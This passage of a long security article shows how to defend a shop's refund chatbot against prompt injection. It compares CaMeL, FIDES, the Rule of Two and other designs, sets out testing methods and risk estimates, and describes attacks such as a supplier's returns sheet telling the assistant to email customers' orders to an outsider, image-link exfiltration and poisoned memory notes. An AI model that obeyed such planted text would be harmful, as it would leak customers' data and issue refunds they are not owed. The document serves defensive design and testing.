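The losses in the middle column hardly matter. Few honest customers need the assistant to search other people's orders, and the stranger with order number 4417 can do no more through the assistant than he could on the shop's website. The shop must, however, stop running every call with the full rights of its service account. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise tells security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for.

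The last column limits the assistant much more, because it can no longer issue the refund after reading the supplier's terms. It could issue the refund first, but then it would have decided without the terms. If the customer's order is already in the context when the sheet arrives, the shop also has to stop the reply from loading images, since an image address can send the order details to an outsider without any tool call.

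### CaMeL: a plan made before the untrusted text arrives

CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning") restores some of the lost functions by keeping the supplier's text away from the model that chooses the actions. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed it in 2025, building on Willison's earlier two-model design. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a customer writes that her kettle's lid is cracked and asks for a refund and an email confirmation if the supplier's terms cover the damage.

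1. A privileged model receives her request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It has not received the returns sheet. The program might look like this:

```
order   = find_order(session, "kettle")
sheet   = read_returns_sheet(order.product)
covered = ask_reader("Do these terms cover a cracked lid?", sheet, yes_or_no)
if covered:
    refund(session, order.id, order.paid)
    send_email(session.address, "We have refunded your kettle.")
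```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. On the third line, the interpreter hands the sheet to a quarantined model that has no tools. This model returns a value in the format that the program asked for, here yes or no.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written by the developers checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

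The labels in this program would be roughly these:

| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Order number and price | Order database | The customer and the shop |
| Returns sheet | Supplier | Everyone |
| `covered` | Supplier, through the quarantined model | Everyone |
| Email address | The customer's login | The customer and the shop |

The shop's policies could require the refund's order number and amount to come from the order database, and the email's recipient to come from the login.

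Suppose the sheet contains a passage telling the assistant to email the customer's orders to the supplier. The model that reads the passage can't send email, and no line of the program emails the supplier. The passage can change only the value of `covered`. This holds however persuasive the passage is, because it doesn't depend on either model resisting it.

The supplier can still turn a "no" into a "yes". CaMeL partly addresses this, as *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes, by carrying the label of a condition over to the actions that depend on it. A policy that accepted only trusted inputs for refunds could therefore refuse this refund, because the supplier's sheet decided whether it happened. The shop would have to either trust the supplier's "yes" or send such refunds to staff.

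The guarantee also depends on several assumptions, including that the user's request can be trusted. That makes sense for an employee with an office assistant. In the shop, the user may be the stranger, and CaMeL would write a program to refund order 4417 at his request. The refund tool's ownership check stops him, and the shop needs that check with or without CaMeL.

Developers also have to label the sources correctly and write a policy for every dangerous tool. Without the policies, separating the models isn't always enough. Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL with its policies turned off, using a task that asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs, the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each tool to carry out whatever the file requested, and the attack in the file succeeded.

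Finally, the interpreter has to track labels without gaps. Garby and colleagues found places where CaMeL's labels fail to follow a secret, for instance when a leak depends on a step that the program skipped. CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is complete, and its creators have called formalisation a "crucial direction". Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents with a computer-checked proof of this kind, though the proof doesn't cover what an attacker learns from whether a program finishes.

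### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the benchmark that most of this research uses. It contains 97 realistic tasks set in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, and 629 security test cases that plant hostile instructions in the data the agent reads. Researchers count how many user tasks the agent completes and how many attacks achieve the attacker's goal.

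Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026) report in *MetaPermit* that CaMeL's published result was 77% of tasks completed with almost no successful attacks, using 2.8 times as many tokens. Their own tests on two newer models, with attacks present, gave more mixed results. They also used AgentDyn, a set of 60 open-ended tasks in which outside text sometimes contains instructions the agent should follow. The table combines the rates they report for each environment.

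| Model | Tasks | Completed without a defence | Completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | AgentDojo | 65% | 67% |
| Qwen3-235B | AgentDyn | 58% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | AgentDojo | 72% | 41% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | AgentDyn | 47% | 0% |

Across both sets of tasks, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 26.5% to 0.5% on Qwen and from 2.9% to 0.3% on MiniMax. On AgentDojo, it did not reduce Qwen's performance, perhaps because attacks often disrupt an undefended agent's work even when they fail.

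CaMeL's score of zero on every open-ended task is suspicious, especially since Ma and colleagues were testing it as a rival to their own system. The result may still be mostly right, because AgentDyn tests whether an agent can follow useful instructions that turn up later in a web page, and a program written in advance can't. But the score also depends on how the tools are described. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that the tool descriptions must state the format of each tool's output, because the privileged model has to write code to handle that output before seeing any. AgentDojo's standard descriptions omit the format, so a test that used them unchanged would understate what CaMeL can do.

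Other groups have also measured completion well below 77%. Nikolaou and colleagues ran the 97 AgentDojo tasks on Claude Haiku 4.5 without any attacks, and CaMeL completed 49. In 17 of the others, both CaMeL and their extended version of it blocked the agent's plan, so the policies stopped legitimate work. Another 22 failed under both because the plan didn't do what the user had asked, and a stronger model would probably fix some of those.

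Garby and colleagues ran each of the 16 banking tasks three times. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as it completed with the policies off. They got the same count with both models they tried, so the policies seem a likelier cause of the low count than weak planning.

### FIDES: hiding only what would taint the context

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), uses similar labels but doesn't require a complete plan in advance. Its planner works step by step, like an ordinary agent. It reads trusted results directly, and the system replaces untrusted ones with named variables. The refund assistant could read the order but would see only a variable name in place of the supplier's sheet. It could then pass the sheet to another tool unread, ask a quarantined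 model about it, or open it and accept tighter limits on later actions.

When the planner combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people allowed to read both may read it. If $S_x$ and $S_y$ are the sets of permitted readers, a message containing both pieces may go to recipients $R$ only if

$$R \subseteq S_x \cap S_y.$$

A second rule allows consequential actions, such as refunds, only when untrusted data did not influence the decision. The first rule alone would not stop a prompt injection, but it would limit where the data could go.

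FIDES can also consider how much information a value holds. The answer to "Do these terms cover a cracked lid?" is a single bit, which is too small to contain hidden instructions, so a policy may let it influence a refund but not allow free text from the same sheet to do so. However, a supplier who controls that bit can still get the customer an undeserved refund.

Costa and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when no attack was present.

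| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Adding policy checks to an ordinary agent cut its average task completion across the four environments from 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered only 8 points of the loss. With o1, a stronger reasoning model of the time, FIDES completed 16 points more than the ordinary agent with checks. Some failures came from the planner mixing up its variables, which should happen less often with better models. Other failures were intended, such as those on the many banking tasks that ask the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, which the policy forbids.

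The policy checks cut successful attacks from 152 to zero against the ordinary agent and from 21 to zero against FIDES. These counts leave out attacks that AgentDojo scores as successes but that broke no policy, including some that only changed the wording of a text. A supplier's attack that altered a summary of the returns terms would therefore not have been counted.

### Six patterns for narrower applications

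*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the view that a general-purpose agent built on current language models is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. It describes six ways to build a more limited agent, each requiring that untrusted text the agent has read cannot trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | Restriction | The refund assistant under it | What hostile text can still do |
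|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never receives their results | Sends the customer a link to her order or a refund form | Pick a different action from the list |
| Plan then execute | Tool results cannot add or change steps | Reads the sheet, then emails the customer | Change the text of the email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Sorts each sheet into "covered" or "not covered" | Get its own sheet misfiled |
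| Dual LLM | The model with tools never reads untrusted text | Passes on an answer from the sheet unread | Change that answer |
| Code then execute | A program fixes the steps, as in CaMeL | Runs the kettle program above | Change values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the customer's message before the model writes its reply | Looks up the terms and replies from them alone | Influence which terms it looks up |

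For a customer service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the first and last patterns. Unlike CaMeL and FIDES, these two offer some protection against a hostile customer. They would make the shop's assistant much safer, but it would send people to a refund form instead of issuing refunds itself.

### The Rule of Two and human approval

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent to meet at most two of Willison's three conditions for data theft in one session. Meta widens two of the conditions. Access to sensitive systems counts as well as access to private data, and changing something counts as well as communicating with the outside, so the rule also covers an undeserved refund that leaks no data. An agent that needs all three must be supervised, through a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

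The refund assistant has all three even without the supplier's sheet, because customers' messages are untrustworthy input. The shop could remove one of the three by letting only staff use the assistant, and only with the shop's own documents, by removing its access to orders and payments, or by having it draft refunds for staff to issue. Meta's worked examples make similar choices, but Meta reports no measurements of how well the rule works or how many tasks it prevents.

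Meta lets an agent change configuration within a session. For example, the agent can browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it accesses internal systems. A developer who relies on a new session to clear untrusted text must make sure no shared memory carries that text into the new session.

If the shop requires a person to approve all 300 refunds a day, that person must still be reading the requests by the 280th. Suppose one refund in 3,000 is fraudulent. The approver would see a fraudulent request about every ten days, and could approve everything unread and be right 99.97% of the time. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, and Meta warns of users who confirm blindly. None of them measures how often this happens, so the shop would have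 to measure it itself, for instance by adding test requests that staff should refuse.

The approval screen matters as much as the approver's attention. If it displays only "Refund £90, order 4417, voucher", the approver has no more information than the gateway did. If it also displays the name on the order beside the name on the login, the approver can easily see the mismatch. But code can compare names more consistently than a tired person can, so the shop should save its staff for checks that code can't do, such as judging whether a photograph shows a cracked lid.

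Vendors are working on common ways to enforce such rules. In September 2026, OWASP (2026), an open-source security community, announced that its generative AI project had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. According to the announcement, the standard extends the project's guidance towards enforcement while agents run. The announcement doesn't list the standard's requirements, so readers can't judge from it how strict the standard is.

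### What an attacker can do within the rules

All these designs control which actions untrusted text can cause, but they do much less to ensure that the text is true. If the supplier's sheet lists cracked lids as covered but the contract does not cover them, the quarantined model reads the sheet correctly and answers "yes", every label is right, and the shop pays a refund it doesn't owe.

Garby and colleagues measured a more serious version of this problem. They ran their own agent under attack 1,296 times across three models, and only two attacks succeeded. Both came from the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. To prevent this attack, the agent would have to recognise the file's contents as suspicious, or the system would have to ban payments based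 on files, which would also block the user's real request. CaMeL's creators found the same case in their evaluation and excluded it from the attacks CaMeL tries to prevent.

Garby and colleagues' agent can make payments based on files because of endorsement, an explicit step in the program that marks untrusted data as trusted. When the researchers removed this step, the agent blocked both attacks but could no longer do several legitimate tasks. Reviewers can find every endorsement in the code, which is an advantage over exceptions buried in a policy. But the model writes the endorsements along with the rest of the program, and by default nothing stops it from endorsing too freely.

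The developers' policies can also be wrong or incomplete. CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, so rules about order are awkward to express. If the shop wants a photograph checked before every refund, it needs a rule about the whole program, which Nikolaou and colleagues would write as

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{refund} \Rightarrow \text{photo\_checked}).$$

This means that on every path through the program, any refund comes after a photo check. Their extension tests such rules before the program runs. It caught all seven unsafe plans in a simulated security team's work, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. They designed the seven rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows that the gap exists but not how often it matters.

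One of those seven rules also shows how easily a policy can be weaker than its author intended. Its description requires human approval before the agent isolates a computer from the network, but its formula requires only that the agent has already called the tool that requests approval. Unless that tool halts the program if the human refuses, the agent could isolate the computer anyway and still satisfy the rule.

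Data can also leak through permitted actions. Suppose the assistant orders a free replacement lid from the supplier whenever a customer's record shows an earlier complaint. The order contains only a part number, but a supplier who knows the shop's practice learns that the customer has complained. Costa and colleagues state that FIDES does not prevent this kind of leak, in which private data determines which tools the agent calls. It also does not cover what an outsider could learn from timing. Preventing all such leaks would mean forbidding almost every outgoing action once the agent had read anything private, which they consider too restrictive.

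### Whether the restrictions are worth their cost

Costa and colleagues argue that banking, medicine and other critical uses need deterministic guarantees, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect better training and attack detection to remain brittle. Like David C, they reason that an attacker can keep rewording an attack until a model fails, whereas a policy check always returns the same result for the same labels.

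Ma and colleagues argue that these designs give up too much usefulness because fixed policies must anticipate what users will want. In their alternative, MetaPermit, a model answers five set questions about each proposed action, such as whether the user's request justifies its arguments. Fixed rules then turn the answers into a decision. MetaPermit completed 50% to 54% of all attacked tasks, compared with 26% to 42% for CaMeL, and on the two main models the researchers found no malicious call that it had let through.

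That flexibility makes MetaPermit less predictable. When the researchers submitted the same 50 decisions 20 times each, only 42% got the same verdict every time, so MetaPermit may refuse a refund once and approve the same refund later. A model that made the decisions directly was even less consistent, at 32%. An agent using MetaPermit also completed far fewer open-ended tasks than an undefended agent, so the trade-off remains.

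A more radical view is that a well-trained model with monitoring is enough. The widely used coding agents Codex and Claude Code lean partly in this direction. According to Ma and colleagues, they combine broad permission rules with a model's judgement of individual actions. Ma and colleagues' results also offer an argument for this view. Out of 1,000 attacked tasks, the undefended MiniMax agent would complete about 615 safely and let about 29 attacks succeed. With CaMeL, it would complete about 260 safely and let 3 attacks succeed. CaMeL is therefore the better choice only if a successful attack does more harm than failing about 14 tasks. On Qwen, which resists attacks less well, that threshold is about a third of one task.

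By those numbers, the trained model's advantage is larger in ordinary use, where most requests contain no attack and the restrictions still block some of those harmless requests. But the numbers come from five standard attack templates, and an attacker who studied the shop's assistant could well do better. Monitoring helps only if somebody can reverse the damage. The shop may be able to cancel a voucher before anyone spends it, but it can't recall an email containing a customer's address.

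The dispute matters most for general-purpose assistants, whose developers can't list the tasks in advance. The refund assistant has perhaps a dozen tasks, and its developers could write and test a program for each instead of having a model write a new one for every customer. The model would only choose the program and fill in the details. A customer with any other request, such as splitting one refund between two cards, would have to wait for staff.

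## Testing the application and estimating the remaining risk

If the refund assistant runs only a dozen fixed programs, the shop can list every payment and email each one should cause, and testers can look for any others. To do this, they need the shop's own rules, which no standard scanner contains.

### Drawing the data flows

David C tells designers to work out how an attacker might corrupt the system, what the attacker would want, and what normal use looks like. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from a company that sells penetration tests, recommends mapping every place where untrusted content can reach the model and deciding the worst outcome for each. For the refund assistant, the map starts with four kinds of text:

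| Text that reaches the model | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| Chat message | Anyone who opens the chat window |
| Returns sheet | The supplier, or anyone who breaks into the supplier's files |
| Delivery note in the order record | The courier |
| Saved memory note | The assistant, using any of the text above |

Each of the four kinds of input could influence the payment interface, the mail server, the customer's browser or the assistant's memory, so there are 16 paths to examine. Developers could easily overlook the courier's note because it sits in the shop's own database. A tester can find it by asking who typed each field.

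The shop then writes down its forbidden outcomes, in terms that a tester can check at the sink. "The assistant must handle refunds responsibly" is too vague to fail a test. These two sentences are specific enough:

- The payment interface issues a refund on an order that the logged-in customer did not place.
- A customer's data goes to an address that neither her account nor her own message supplied.

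The second sentence allows for a customer who wants her order history emailed to her accountant. If the shop bans such emails, the sentence can be shorter and the test will be easier.

### Testing the refund rule

The tester works on a copy of the system with a dummy payment interface and creates one account for a buyer and another for an outsider. The buyer places a £90 order.

1. Logged in as the buyer, the tester asks for a refund. This should succeed. Otherwise a tool that refused everybody would pass the whole test.
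2. The tester calls the refund tool directly, with the outsider's session and the buyer's order number. No model takes part, so wording can't affect the result, and a single payment means the tool has failed.
3. The tester replaces the model with a short script that always requests the forbidden refund. The script behaves like a model that an attacker has completely fooled.
4. The tester puts the real model back and asks for the refund through the website as the outsider, in many different wordings.

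After each step, the tester checks what the dummy payment interface received. The assistant's reply is poor evidence of this, because a model can write that it is unable to help after the tool has already sent a payment, or that it issued a refund when none was sent.

The second step follows David C's advice to assume that an attacker can use the tools directly. The third can find faults that the second misses, even when every component passes its own test. Suppose the application keeps login sessions in a cache and, when busy, sometimes gives the refund tool the previous customer's session. The tool passes the second step because the tester supplies the correct session by hand. In the third step, with several customers logged in at once, the tool may receive the outsider's request with the buyer's session and pay the refund.

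In the fourth step, testers can also check that the assistant gives the same reply about somebody else's order as about one that doesn't exist.

### Testing for a leak

Data can leave by several routes, so the second forbidden outcome takes longer to test. The tester gives a test customer an address with an invented street name that appears nowhere else. In a test copy of the returns sheet, the tester adds a passage asking the assistant to send the customer's details to an address the tester controls. The tester then has an ordinary chat with the assistant about a cracked lid, which makes it read the sheet.

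Afterwards, the tester searches for the street name in outgoing mail, the URLs the browser requested, DNS lookups and new memory notes. The model may have reworded the data, so the tester also reviews every destination the shop's rule doesn't allow.

If the script requests an email to the forbidden address and the mail tool rejects the request, that route is blocked whichever model the shop uses. If the tool sends the email, protection on that route depends on how often the model resists the attack, which the tester has to measure with repeated runs.

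If the assistant has a shared memory, the test has to continue after the chat ends. The tester starts a new chat as a different customer and asks for something related to the planted note, since unrelated requests rarely trigger it.

A good test also checks whether the shop would have noticed the attack. OWASP's *Input threats* lists what to record for each action an agent takes, including the agent's identity, the target, the parameters, whether a policy allowed the action, the outcome, and identifiers that link sessions. The agent must not be able to change these records. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can give early warning. The tester could give a week of logs to a colleague who doesn't know when the test ran and see whether they find it.

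Larry Maccherone of the software company Lumenize, quoted by ReversingLabs, objects that an agent generates its behaviour each time it runs, so nobody can approve that behaviour in advance. Maccherone would rather detect failures quickly and correct them. The objection is fair for any test that uses the real model, and the shop should repeat those tests after every model upgrade. It applies much less to the tests that use the script, because their results depend on ordinary code.

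### What a run of failed attacks shows

Suppose a tester makes $n$ independent attempts and all of them fail. A true success rate of $p$ would produce that result with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit on the rate:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The two tests of Claude models that Willison reported in 2026 had no successes, which gives these limits:

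| Test | Attempts | Upper limit on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public email challenge, Claude Opus 4.6 | 6,000 | 0.05% |
| Anthropic's coding agent in automatic mode, three newer models | 720 | 0.4% |
| The same test, counting each scenario once | 72 | 4.1% |

The last two rows come from the same test, which Anthropic commissioned on its own product. If all attempts within a scenario succeed or fail together, 720 attempts provide no more information than 72. The people in the email challenge probably repeated themselves too, so its limit may also be too low.

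These limits apply only to attacks like the ones in each test, so they don't cover the different kind of attack that later worked on the same automatic mode. Neither test used a refund assistant, so the shop can't use either figure as its own attack success rate.

The rate is higher in public competitions. Damianakis and Psounis report that about 2% of the distinct submissions to two prompt-injection competitions achieved their goal. That figure combines attempts against different defences, from beginners' first tries to experts' last ones, so a skilled attacker would probably succeed more than 2% of the time against the weaker defences and might succeed less often against the strongest.

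### One per cent, a hundred times

An attack with a 1% chance of success is much more dangerous if the attacker can repeat it. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

If all 100 attempts succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 1%. This could happen if an attacker sent the same text 100 times to a model that always responded to it in the same way.

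Most cases lie between these two. Suppose 5% of attack texts work one time in five and the rest never work, so the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks one text and sends it 100 times has about a 5% chance of success, because the attack almost always succeeds eventually if the text can work at all. Sending 100 different texts once each raises the chance to 63%.

In general, if $q$ is the success rate of the chosen text, an attacker who sends that text $n$ times succeeds at least once with probability

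$$1 - \mathbb{E}\big[(1-q)^n\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the texts that the attacker might choose. This is never above the figure for independent attempts at the same average rate. But an attacker who learns from each failure can exceed it, because the later attempts are better than the earlier ones.

The expected number of successes is one in all these cases, because each has 100 attempts with an average success rate of 1%. When attempts succeed or fail together, there are usually no successes and occasionally a great many. A shop that loses £90 per success can use the expected number, but one that fears a single leak of its customer database needs the probability of at least one success.

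### Attacks that benchmarks leave out

A shop might try to avoid some of this testing by choosing a model or filter with a good benchmark score. Damianakis and Psounis examined which attacks such scores cover. Their classification, PIAtlas, sorts attack texts into six classes by what the attacker changes, other than the request itself, to make the model comply. One text can belong to several classes.

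The table gives the percentage of attack templates in each class. A template is the reusable wording around a request. The attack emails in Wu and Maslowski's tests came from LLMail-Inject, a competition whose participants attacked a simulated email assistant and adapted to its defences.

| What the attacker changes | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | AgentDyn | All 13 benchmarks | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
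| The instruction itself | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| The apparent source of the text | 94 | 20 | 82 | 35 | 76 |
| How easily a filter can read the text | 8 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 69 |
| The reason to comply | 89 | 0 | 64 | 29 | 67 |
| The supposed situation or role | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| The form of the response | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

AgentDojo and AgentDyn cover four classes, counting only those with at least 5% of templates, and InjecAgent covers two. The largest difference, in the third row, is that attackers who faced a filter often disguised their text, while disguised text was rare in the benchmarks. A filter could therefore score well on AgentDojo but do badly against attackers who adapt to it.

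The number of test cases can also make a test set seem more varied than it is. Damianakis and Psounis's corpus contains only 36 attack templates for AgentDojo's 629 security test cases. If a model reliably resists one template, all the attacks built on it may fail together, much like repeated attempts within a scenario.

The comparison has three limitations. The competition column comes from a sample of 4,000 templates in one simulated setting, and most submissions failed, so it measures what attackers tried rather than what worked. One benchmark supplied 2,000 of the 4,663 benchmark templates, so it strongly influences the combined column. A language model assigned the classes, although its labels closely matched the first author's labels for 300 of the texts.

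Damianakis and Psounis also classified 13 disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026. Only one used disguised text, or two if a documented variant counts, so in this respect the incidents are closer to the benchmarks than to the competition. The sample is small and consists mostly of systems connected to tools. Many of the attacks depended mainly on how the text arrived or how the data left. PIAtlas excludes both by design, so a benchmark that covered all six classes would still not test the courier's delivery note.

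The gap in benchmark coverage also matters less for designs that restrict actions by the source of data than for filters and models trained to resist attacks. A policy check that blocks an email because the recipient's address came from the supplier gives the same result for all six classes.

For those, the shop can use PIAtlas to plan its own tests. None of the 13 incidents combined more than three classes, so the shop could test every combination of up to three of the six classes, which makes 41 combinations. With five wordings per combination and ten runs per wording, each path from source to sink needs 2,050 runs. At 2p a run, that costs £41 per path, or £656 for all 16. Writing the test texts and reviewing the results would cost far more. Damianakis and Psounis also recommend using human testers who adapt their attacks to the defence, which would add to the cost but cover attacks that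 a fixed list misses.

### Expert votes and recorded incidents

Many companies that can't test everything use OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026) to decide where to start. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For the August 2026 edition, the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. According to ReversingLabs, automated classifiers then sorted the 6,639 records that contained enough detail. Practitioners' votes count for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

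Citadelo sets out the ranks for both years. The last column applies each risk to the refund assistant.

| 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Risk | Example in the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | A supplier's sheet redirects an email |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | A reply contains another customer's address |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The assistant can email any address, although most confirmations go to customers |
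| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | The shop installs a model or library that somebody has tampered with |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | False training data changes the assistant's answers |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | A script runs up the model bill |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | The assistant states the wrong refund window |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | A customer extracts the system prompt |
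| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Document search returns a note meant for staff |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | A browser loads an image address that contains order data |

Prompt injection ranked first in OWASP's 2026 LLM Top 10 because of a vote. On incident counts alone, it would have missed the list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that companies defend against it heavily, "so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) accepts this explanation and describes the low count as a measure of spending on defence.

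A sceptic could reply that experts overrate the risk because the demonstrations are so striking. There is some evidence for this: researchers, not criminals, were behind EchoLeak and the Salesforce leaks, and Citadelo says exploitation in live systems is increasingly rare, although it too mostly credits prevention. OWASP's explanation also has a weakness, because heavy defence doesn't always keep incidents low. Companies have fought data leaks for decades, yet sensitive information disclosure ranks high on incidents as well as votes.

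Incident counts can't settle the argument unless we also know how many applications were exposed and how often they were attacked. Comparing incident rates at well-defended and poorly defended companies would help. The counts may also depend on how incidents are classified. ForcedLeak began with a prompt injection, used an agent with too much access and ended in a data leak, so a classifier could reasonably have filed it under any of the top three risks. Public databases also leave out most flaws in one company's own rules.

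The low count could also be due to timing. David C points out that people first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many unprotected websites had come to depend on databases. LLM applications with access to payments and email are still fairly new, so a similar wave of breaches is possible, though this is only a historical analogy.

The low count and the top rank are both weak evidence of how likely the shop is to suffer an attack. Commercial interests may also have influenced the sources. Invicti, Citadelo and ReversingLabs sell security products or tests, and OWASP lists companies that sell AI security among the project's sponsors.

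Both the votes and the incidents indicate that excessive agency is a high risk. The shop can reduce that risk by removing permissions the assistant doesn't need, regardless of which side is right about prompt injection.

Misinformation shows the opposite pattern, since practitioners ranked it near the bottom but it was near the top of the incident-based ranking. Invicti calls this the widest gap on the list. Testing only for attacks would miss misinformation, so the shop should also check a sample of chats with honest customers, where the assistant might tell a customer she has 60 days to return a kettle when she has 30.

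### The risks that remain after the controls

The list above covers the whole industry. The table below sorts the risks that would remain in the refund assistant after the shop had corrected and tested its tools.

| Kind | Cause | Control that reduces it | How to measure what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled model | The model has no enforced boundary between instructions and data | Fewer permissions, and checks on where data came from | Run the script for the worst case and repeated attacks for the success rate |
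| Missed or false alarm | Attacks and honest messages can look alike | A threshold suited to the possible damage | Score labelled samples of the shop's own messages |
| False document | A permitted source contains untrue terms | Comparison with the signed contract | Check a sample of paid refunds against contracts |
| False claim | No record shows whether the lid cracked | A photograph, and a limit per customer | Inspect a random sample of returned goods |
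| Wrong answer | The model misstates the policy without any attack | Fixed wording for important terms | Check a random sample of replies |
| Revealing behaviour | Replies or actions depend on private data | The same refusal for every unavailable order | Compare replies when a record does and doesn't exist |
| Careless approval | Staff see hundreds of valid requests | Fewer requests and a clearer screen | Add test requests that staff should refuse |
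| Change after testing | Someone updates the model, prompt or documents | A review before each change | Rerun the tests and compare the results |

Some of these measurements give a rate that the shop can use in a calculation. For instance, the false-claim sample could show that 2% of returned goods have no fault. The behaviour comparison shows only whether a leak exists, not its cost, which depends on what an outsider could do with the answer.

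### An expected loss for one leak

The table's first row includes the leak in which a supplier's sheet leads the assistant to email a customer's details to an outsider. Suppose the shop has fixed the order search, so each chat can reach only one customer's records, but still lets the assistant email any address. All the figures below are assumptions.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Hostile sheets, $h$ | One every two years, or 0.5 a year |
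| Chats that read each sheet before the shop removes it, $n$ | 200 |
| Chance that a chat leaks data, $p$ | 1% |
| Cost of each leaked record, $c$ | £500 |
| Cost of one investigation if anything leaks, $F$ | £20,000 |

If $A$ is the chance that a hostile sheet causes at least one leak, the expected yearly loss is

$$h\,(n p c + A F).$$

Only $A$ depends on whether the chats succeed or fail together.

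| | Independent chats | Chats that all succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected leaks per hostile sheet | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one leak | 86.6% | 1% |
| Yearly cost of leaked records | £500 | £500 |
| Yearly cost of investigations | £8,660 | £100 |
| Expected yearly loss | £9,160 | £600 |

The true figure probably lies between the two, because every chat includes the same hostile passage but each has a different customer and the model's output varies. To narrow the range, a tester would have to run many chats with each of several hostile sheets and check whether a few sheets cause most of the leaks.

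The shop could stop this leak by letting the assistant email only the address on the customer's account. If three customers a day want a copy sent elsewhere and each request costs £5 in staff time, the rule costs £5,475 a year. At that cost, it is worth adding if chats are independent, but not if they all succeed or fail together. But most customers can forward the email themselves, so the rule would probably cost much less and be worth adding in either case.

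Permissions affect the result much more than this. Suppose the assistant still searched every order under its service account, and one successful attack could leak 50,000 customers' details at a cost of £40 each, or £2 million in total. With independent chats, the expected loss would be £866,000 a year. A model ten times better at resisting the attack would reduce this to about £181,000. Correcting the order search instead would reduce it to £9,160 with the same model. In ReversingLabs' article, Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, similarly recommends spending less on hardening inputs and more on limiting what an agent can reach if an attack succeeds.

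The number of hostile sheets is the least certain assumption. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. At that rate, a shop with 400 supplier documents would probably have none. But a supplier's sheet is a better target than a random web page, because it is read by an assistant with access to customer records. If a hostile sheet appeared once every 50 years instead of once every two, the expected loss for independent chats would fall to about £366 a year.

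### Deciding whether to accept the risk

The shop's losses average £9,160 a year, but in most years it loses nothing, and in a year with a hostile sheet it probably loses about £21,000. The shop has to ask whether it could afford such a year, and whether its customers could tolerate the leak.

If either answer is no, the refund assistant may be a poor use of an LLM by David C's test. The shop should decide how much loss it will accept before testing, when nobody has a result to defend. It might accept a leak of one customer's order details at a time, but not of the whole database. Whoever is accountable for the loss should sign off on that limit, since the platform team can't judge how much harm a leaked order would do.

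A kettle shop could reasonably accept the risk. If the shop sold HIV tests, one leaked order could cause a customer irreparable harm, and even an attack success rate of one in 10,000 might be too high. The shop could instead keep the assistant for general product questions, remove its access to orders and email, and handle refunds through an ordinary web form.
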